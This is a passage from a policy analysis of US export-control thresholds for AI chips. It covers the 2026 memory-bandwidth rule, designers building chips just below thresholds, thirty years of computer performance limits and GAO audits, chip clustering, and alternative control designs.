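The letter did not bind TSMC or Chinese designers. A chip designed by a Shanghai company with the H20's low TPP and high memory bandwidth would still have been below the published thresholds. By 2025, though, the foundry would have had to presume that the chip was restricted, and the December 2024 controls covered stacks of fast memory sold separately.

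### Memory bandwidth in the January 2026 rule

The US government wrote a memory-bandwidth limit for processors into the regulations in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security moved some exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that the chip has

TPP < 21,000 **and** total DRAM bandwidth < 6,500 GB/s.

DRAM is used in both HBM stacks and ordinary graphics memory, and the limit counts all of it, whether inside or outside the package. In *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, describes the two numbers as a proxy for a chip's ability to train advanced AI. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and 4,800 GB/s of bandwidth, is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X, which the bureau also names as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s of bandwidth, so the TPP limit again matches a product almost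 exactly.

Under the 2026 rule, a chip that reaches either limit loses the chance of case-by-case review, whereas under the October 2022 rule a chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds. But the 2026 rule governs only how officials treat applications for chips that already need a licence. It does not add memory bandwidth to 3A090, so a chip with a low enough TPP can still have as much bandwidth as its designer can buy.

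The H200's advantage over the H20 for running a chatbot is smaller than the difference in their TPP. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP but only 20 percent more memory bandwidth, so it would decode only about 20 percent faster for a single user. Its advantage in training is much greater. IFP also puts the H200 ahead of Huawei's Ascend 910C, then the best Chinese chip, by about 32 percent in processing power and 50 percent in memory bandwidth.

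Applicants must also report the chip's link bandwidth, the amount of memory in its package and its peak power consumption, though the rule limits none of them. The definition of link bandwidth is almost the same as in 2022, but it now excludes traffic to other integrated circuits in the same package. This exclusion would have settled the dispute over the 896 GB/s link between the BR100's two dies in Biren's favour, but the definition applies only to applications under the new policy.

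### Why the 2026 rule does not help Chinese designs

The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes. A chip that TSMC makes for a Chinese designer and ships from Taiwan to China therefore does not qualify, however far it is below the two limits.

The restriction is partly financial. A US laboratory must test every shipment, which IAPS points out forces Nvidia to import its Taiwanese-made chips first. President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on such chips on the same day, so the government collects the tariff when Nvidia imports them.

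Sending a Chinese design to China by way of the United States would not solve the problem, because the chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule. The total TPP that a supplier exports to China also cannot exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers for the same product, so the ceiling is zero for a chip that has never had an American customer. IAPS, citing another think tank's estimate, puts the ceiling for the H200 and its equivalents at about 900,000 chips.

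In its original form, Biren's BR100 would have met both numerical limits, with a TPP of 16,384 and a memory bandwidth of 1,640 GB/s, about a third of the H200's. Even without Biren's Entity Listing, TSMC's application to send the BR100 to Shanghai would have faced a presumption of denial, while Nvidia could seek case-by-case review for the H200, which has almost the same computing power.

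## Arguments for and against controlling chips by performance threshold

The case for performance thresholds rests on three premises: a published threshold applies equally to every supplier, a threshold set high enough does not restrict ordinary trade, and a chip limited to stay below it is less useful to a military or a laboratory training the largest AI models than the chip its designer wanted to make. The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on the second premise when it described its October 2022 rule as a "calibrated approach" that would not "unduly interfere with commercial trade". Critics dispute all three premises. Many of their objections predate AI chips, because the United States had already used performance thresholds to control computers for thirty years.

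### One number for every supplier

A public threshold lets a supplier work out for itself whether a sale needs a licence, and lets a designer plan a chip years ahead. Officials do not have to guess what a buyer intends. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, recorded the same argument from defenders of the computer thresholds. They said that a single measure gave industry and government a common way to classify every type of machine, and that officials could raise the threshold as technology advanced. Some added that an imperfect benchmark was better than none.

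One objection is that the same threshold burdens companies unequally. Nvidia sells most of its chips outside China, so it could keep selling the full-strength H100 to other customers and make the H800 as a variant for China. A Shanghai designer with nearly all its customers in China has to apply the limit to its main product. Defenders can reply that the policy is meant to constrain China, and that treating suppliers alike only requires that no supplier may take an order that another had to refuse. Washington's 2022 letters to Nvidia and AMD did not meet even this minimal standard, because they did not bind TSMC.

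### Why designs gather just below a line

Publishing the threshold also lets designers know exactly what limit to stay under. Economists call the resulting cluster just below a threshold "bunching". France, for example, applies extra labour rules to firms with 50 or more employees, and it has far more firms with 49 employees than with 50.

How far the effect reaches depends on what it costs to cross the line. Suppose a chip would earn its designer $100 million at full performance and $70 million just below the threshold. If crossing the threshold cost a fee of $10 million, the designer would pay the fee and keep $90 million. If officials will almost certainly refuse a licence, the full version earns nothing and the designer takes the $70 million. In general, the designer moves below the line when

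profit just below the line > profit from the best design − cost of crossing.

A modest fee affects only products slightly above the threshold, while a presumption of denial also affects products far above it. For example, Biren's BR100 had more than three times the computing score at which the 2022 rule applied, yet Biren still had a reason to look for a compliant version.

Economists measure bunching by counting products at each value and looking for a surplus just below the threshold and a gap just above it. There are too few AI chips to do this, so the evidence consists of single cases, such as the H20, whose TPP is 1 percent below its limit, and the revised BR100, whose link speed is 4 percent below. The A100 is slightly above several thresholds, but Nvidia designed it before they existed, so it is not evidence against bunching.

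Performance density limits encourage a different kind of bunching, because they allow a chip more computing power if the die is larger. A designer can lower a chip's density by filling out the die with cache. Carmakers responded in much the same way when Japan set fuel-economy standards by weight class, with easier targets for heavier cars. The economists Koichiro Ito and James Sallee found that manufacturers had made some models just heavy enough to reach the next class.

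Officials can weaken the incentive to design chips just below a threshold by making restrictions increase in steps. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a law firm's summary of the October 2023 rule, describes one such step, a notification requirement for chips just below the restricted level. Chinese designers still faced a sharp increase in restrictions at this step, because the notification exception did not cover the design file.

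Bunching just below a performance threshold does not by itself show that the rule has failed. A rule that stops sales above a threshold is bound to produce sales below it, and the rule can still work if designers give up enough capability to comply.

### Thirty years of computer thresholds

The older US thresholds show how a fixed limit becomes outdated. From the early 1990s, officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table shows the level above which exporters needed a licence to sell to China. Its figures come from McLoughlin and Fergusson and from the Bureau of Industry and Security.

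| Year | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| February 2000 | 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new unit |
| 2023 | 70 weighted teraflops, up from 29 |

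The MTOPS threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, about doubling every year. Without those increases, it would have covered ordinary office equipment. McLoughlin and Fergusson put new desktop computers in 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the level that defined a high-performance computer in 1992.

The unit aged too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had by then learned to do for sound and video. This could overstate a machine's scientific capability by a factor of two. The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, counted only 64-bit additions and multiplications and gave each processor a weight:

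Adjusted Peak Performance = sum of (weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second).

The weight was 0.9 for vector processors, a specialised type used in many supercomputers of the time, and 0.3 for all others. A vector machine therefore reached the 0.75 threshold at about 0.8 trillion operations per second, and a cluster of ordinary processors reached it at 2.5 trillion. The bureau chose 0.75 partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary computers were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest machines.

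These thresholds followed the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that coordinate export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security raised the new threshold in 2011 and again with its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised it from 29 to 70 because large business servers had come close to 29. The member states expected the increase to allow for "a few years' growth". Earlier, in 2006, the bureau admitted that it had "repeatedly overlooked" a 500 MTOPS limit elsewhere in its regulations while raising the main threshold.

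### What the auditors found

GAO, the auditing office of Congress, examined these increases several times and was seldom satisfied. Its 1998 report *Export Controls* recorded 395 computer export licences issued in fiscal year 1995 and only 42 in 1997, after the 1996 increase. The increase shifted customer screening from officials to exporters, whose reports to the government were incomplete.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective and criticised the president's reasons for the new level of 28,000 MTOPS. A study for the Defense and Commerce departments had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers up to that level, but the president's report discussed only 22 of them and did not assess how any specific use would affect national security. Officials set the threshold slightly above 26,000 MTOPS because the industry expected an eight-processor computer with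 that rating to be widely available in early 2001. In 2022 officials apparently also based the chip threshold on a product, the A100, but set it so that the A100 fell just inside the controls.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reviewed the increase in the export-control threshold from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. Officials had justified the increase by predicting wide sales of servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors. According to IT World Canada, GAO surveyed ten companies, found only one with such a server, and called the decision "analytically weak".

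In the 1990s officials kept raising the performance threshold so that American companies could go on selling, but since 2022 they have left the chip limit at 4800 and added lower ones beneath it. A fixed limit does not permit sales of better chips to China, but it increasingly burdens ordinary trade as products for homes and offices exceed a limit meant for data centres. The RTX 4090 gaming card was already above 4800 in October 2022.

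Adjusting the threshold automatically would avoid both neglect and lobbying. GAO listed proposals to tie the threshold to the list of the 500 fastest computers or to let a company export a machine once it had sold 100 or 500 units in the United States. A government official objected that sales figures have nothing to do with national security. The January 2026 policy on chips like the H200 partly revives the second proposal by requiring that the product already be on sale in the United States.

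### Whether a chip below the line is less useful

The third premise depends on a connection between the regulated performance measure and the uses that worry officials. For many military purposes the connection is weak, because a military can do a great deal with chips far below any current threshold. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat the frequently cited example of the F-22, then the most advanced US fighter, which engineers designed on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, about a quarter of what a mass-produced processor later reached.

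Supporters of the controls can answer that the October 2022 rule concerned high-end computing. The bureau named AI and exascale supercomputers, which do at least a billion billion operations per second. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that even in nuclear weapons design, a first weapon needs little computing, while later generations need much more.

Another problem with performance thresholds is that companies can design chips to fit them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people treat it as a target. Before the thresholds, a chip with a lot of computing power usually had fast memory and fast links to other chips too, because a designer gains little from one without the others. Officials could therefore use computing power as a rough guide to the rest. Once a rule limits computing power alone, a designer has reason to hold it down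 and spend the money on memory and links, as Nvidia did with the H20.

The older measures had the same weakness even before anyone designed products around them. GAO wrote in 1998 that MTOPS indicated raw performance "but not the actual performance of a given machine for a given application". Experts at a 1997 meeting sponsored by the Defense Department found that a computer's performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. Adjusted Peak Performance suited scientific simulation much better, but it ignored the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. The A100, the chip Washington most wanted to keep from China in 2022, does 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second. Even with the higher weight, it would score only 17.6, well below the existing computer threshold of 29.

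Hawkins and Vuduc (2025), in *Back to Bits*, treat this succession of units as a sign that nobody has a sound basis for measuring computation. They propose measuring how much information an operation's output preserves about its inputs. In simple cases their measure is close to TPP, because both scale with the length of the input numbers. This is modest evidence that TPP is a reasonable measure of arithmetic, though TPP still leaves out how fast the chip can fetch its data.

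Gupta and colleagues call the whole approach "whack-a-mole" and "deeply flawed" because better training software makes weak chips more useful and because the thresholds don't account for how people will use the resulting models. The first objection is strong, although better software also helps owners of unrestricted chips. The second is less persuasive because officials can't rely much on a buyer's declared purpose.

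The best evidence that downgraded chips hold a company back comes from DeepSeek, which managed well with them. According to ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from an American law and economics centre, DeepSeek programmed 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 (15 percent) to manage traffic between chips, when they might otherwise have done arithmetic. This also took scarce engineers away from other work. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. As a buyer, Liang has reason to complain about the ban, but he probably would not have singled it out if chips below the threshold had worked equally well.

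### Many weak machines instead of one strong one

In 2000, GAO called the computer controls ineffective, mainly because users could connect many uncontrolled machines into clusters. Clusters built from ordinary parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold the president had just announced. Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". A House of Representatives committee had reported in 1999 that Chinese users were connecting less powerful American computers in this way.

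AI chips are easier to combine than those computers were, because data-centre chips are designed to work in large groups. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the chip controls rest on the assumption that restricted buyers can be prevented from combining weaker chips, but provide no means of preventing it. Nvidia's driver software stops RTX 4090 gaming cards from exchanging data directly, but Gupta and colleagues report that Tiny Corp., an American startup, published modified drivers in June 2024 that remove the restriction.

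Combining machines adds work and expense. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. That work has largely gone away, but buyers still have to pay for the extra hardware. By Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures, a buyer limited to the H20 pays about five times as much for the same computing power as a buyer of the B300, before paying for the extra electricity and space. For a customer with enough money, a threshold on single chips is therefore more like a heavy tax on computing power than a limit on it.

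Needing several weak chips to replace each strong one can hold back large projects. A laboratory that needs a hundred thousand strong chips may not be able to buy, power and connect enough weak ones, but a military group that needs a few hundred probably can.

### Whether officials can revise their way out

Defenders of thresholds often respond to specific failures by noting that the rules can be revised. For example, the bureau closed a gap in the October 2022 rule a year later. SemiAnalysis had compared that rule to Swiss cheese and predicted that officials would patch the holes, though it doubted the bans would achieve their goals. When the revised rule appeared, press reports said companies should expect updates at least once a year.

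Nvidia shipped large numbers of A800s and H800s to China in the year between the two versions of the rule, which weakened the policy. Buyers can also prepare for a revision they see coming. Gupta and colleagues describe Chinese companies stockpiling chips whenever they expect new restrictions, and suggest that talk of controlling the H20 might encourage more of it. Changing the rule without notice would prevent stockpiling, but it would also give up the predictability that made a public threshold attractive.

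Threshold changes are harder on designers than on buyers, because a threshold may change before a chip designed to stay under it is finished. The designer then gains little by complying and has more reason to move to a foundry that the US government cannot influence.

Revision can also loosen the controls. In December 2025, US senators from both parties introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would bar the Commerce Department for 30 months from licensing exports of chips more advanced than those China could already buy. Its sponsors wanted to stop the administration from relaxing the limits. There is a precedent in a 1998 defence law, which requires a report to Congress 60 days before the executive raises the threshold for computers. Such a law makes the rule more predictable but slower to correct.

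### The alternatives on the same tests

The table applies the three premises to the current thresholds and six alternatives.

| Control | Same for every supplier? | Burden on ordinary trade | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP and density | Yes | Small, given the gaming exemption | More memory bandwidth, more chips |
| Computing power alone | Yes | Covers gaming cards | The same |
| Architectural limits | Yes | Small if well chosen | A different architecture |
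| Named organisations | No | Small | Front companies |
| Foundry checks | No, since they now depend on the designer's nationality | Covers phones, televisions and cars | False statements, Chinese foundries |
| Quantity caps | Depends on the cap | Small below the cap | Smuggling, several buyers acting as one |
| Country-wide bans | Yes | The largest | Smuggling, domestic production |

**Computing power alone** is the simplest threshold. Before the October 2023 revision, Bill Drexel of the Washington think tank CNAS told The Economist that using it would be simpler than seeking a "sweet spot" between computing power and link speed. He also warned that it would restrict less powerful chips and could affect the $40 billion-a-year market for video-game graphics chips. The bureau largely adopted this approach, then needed the exemption and the notification procedure to limit the effects Drexel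 had described.

**Architectural limits** would restrict features such as memory bandwidth or cache size. Ning and Wentzlaff's results suggest that a combination of features predicts AI performance much better than computing power does. Before 2006, the bureau considered similar limits for computers. It rejected formulas that included memory or link bandwidth because they were hard to define and would have required more confidential data from manufacturers. In the same review it rejected a simple count of processors, and GAO's experts could not agree on what a processor was. The bureau adopted link bandwidth anyway in 2022, and Biren's engineer could soon point to several ways of calculating it.

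An industry advisory committee considered a forerunner of performance density, a ratio of electrical power and performance to the size of a computer's box, but dropped it because two equally fast machines could have boxes of different sizes. A chip designer can similarly change the area of a die, although silicon costs far more than sheet metal.

Controlling a component avoids some of these problems. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory, which few companies make and every leading AI chip needs. This works only until Chinese manufacturers can supply the memory themselves.

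Restricting sales to named organisations is the natural choice if the concern is who uses the chips. The Entity List leaves other Chinese customers free to buy, but a listed organisation can easily buy under another name. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a weapons research institute of the Chinese army. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* reports that Huawei used shell companies to obtain about 2 million dies from TSMC. A performance threshold would not have stopped either buyer from lying, but a chip above the threshold needs a licence whoever the buyer claims to be.

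Foundry checks make the foundry responsible for checking a chip, because it has the best view of the design. In 2000, GAO described the comparable idea of rating a computer by what its owner could upgrade it to. A machine with one processor and three empty slots would count as having four processors. Applied to chips, the same principle would count disabled links and idle arithmetic units, which would remove most of the incentive to disable them. It would also restrict many harmless products, as the presumption against Chinese designs already does.

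**Quantity caps** are the only option in the table that directly targets the combining of weak chips. The January 2026 policy includes one. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have limited how much computing power many countries could import, but the Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal. A cap depends on an accurate count, and CSIS notes that chips are small, easy to conceal and made by the millions. It also describes a Singapore case in which three men allegedly bought $390 million worth of servers under false pretences through a company called Luxuriate Your Life.

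Inspections have not kept track of exported computers in the past. In January 2002 a US official testified that about 700 end-use checks on exported computers were overdue and that China had refused access to some advanced machines. Chips that measured their own use might do better, but Ansari finds no working prototype and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years.

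**Country-wide bans** set no performance threshold, so designers cannot make chips that fall just under one, but they block more legitimate trade than other controls. CSIS doubts that the Cold War embargo on the Soviet Union is a useful model, because the goods were large and slow to change and the two economies traded little besides grain. Since January 2025, foundries have had to presume that logic chips made at 16 nm and below are restricted. In November 2026, the bureau stopped letting designers of Chinese chips overcome this presumption by transistor count. The rule now comes close to a ban on those chips, though a licence can still lift the restriction.

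None of the seven does well on all three tests. Thresholds work best when officials need many companies in several countries to apply the same rule without consulting them, and worst against a determined designer or a well-funded buyer. The US government has never relied on thresholds alone, and each addition since 2023 has made the system harder to evade but less like a public number that applies equally to everyone.

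### How long the controls have to work

Much of the disagreement is about time horizons. ICLE's brief describes the positions on chip controls in general. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, supports strong controls because he expected extremely powerful AI by 2026 or 2027, in which case a few years of restricted supply would matter a great deal. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, thinks the controls mainly encourage China to build its own industry over a longer period. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis thinks the restrictions will cause China to win in the long run, unless AI has a decisive effect soon.

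CSIS is closer to Thompson, calling the controls "at best a short-term palliative" without public investment in American chipmaking and research. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the controls had failed and had spurred Chinese competitors. Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, so he has an interest in opposing them, but the growth of MetaX and Moore Threads fits his account. That same month, China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of unilateral bullying and protectionism over its guidance on Huawei's chips, but like Huang, it was not asking for a better-designed threshold.

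If time is short, a threshold with many gaps can still be worthwhile, because a laboratory that needs five times the money or an extra year may miss the period that matters. Over ten years, the gaps matter less than the incentive the threshold gives Chinese customers to buy from SMIC. Thompson would therefore drop the controls on chips but keep China from buying the machines that make advanced ones. If dropping the controls also covered chips made to order, an unlisted designer such as MetaX could return to TSMC with a chip of any performance, while SMIC would find it harder to replace TSMC.
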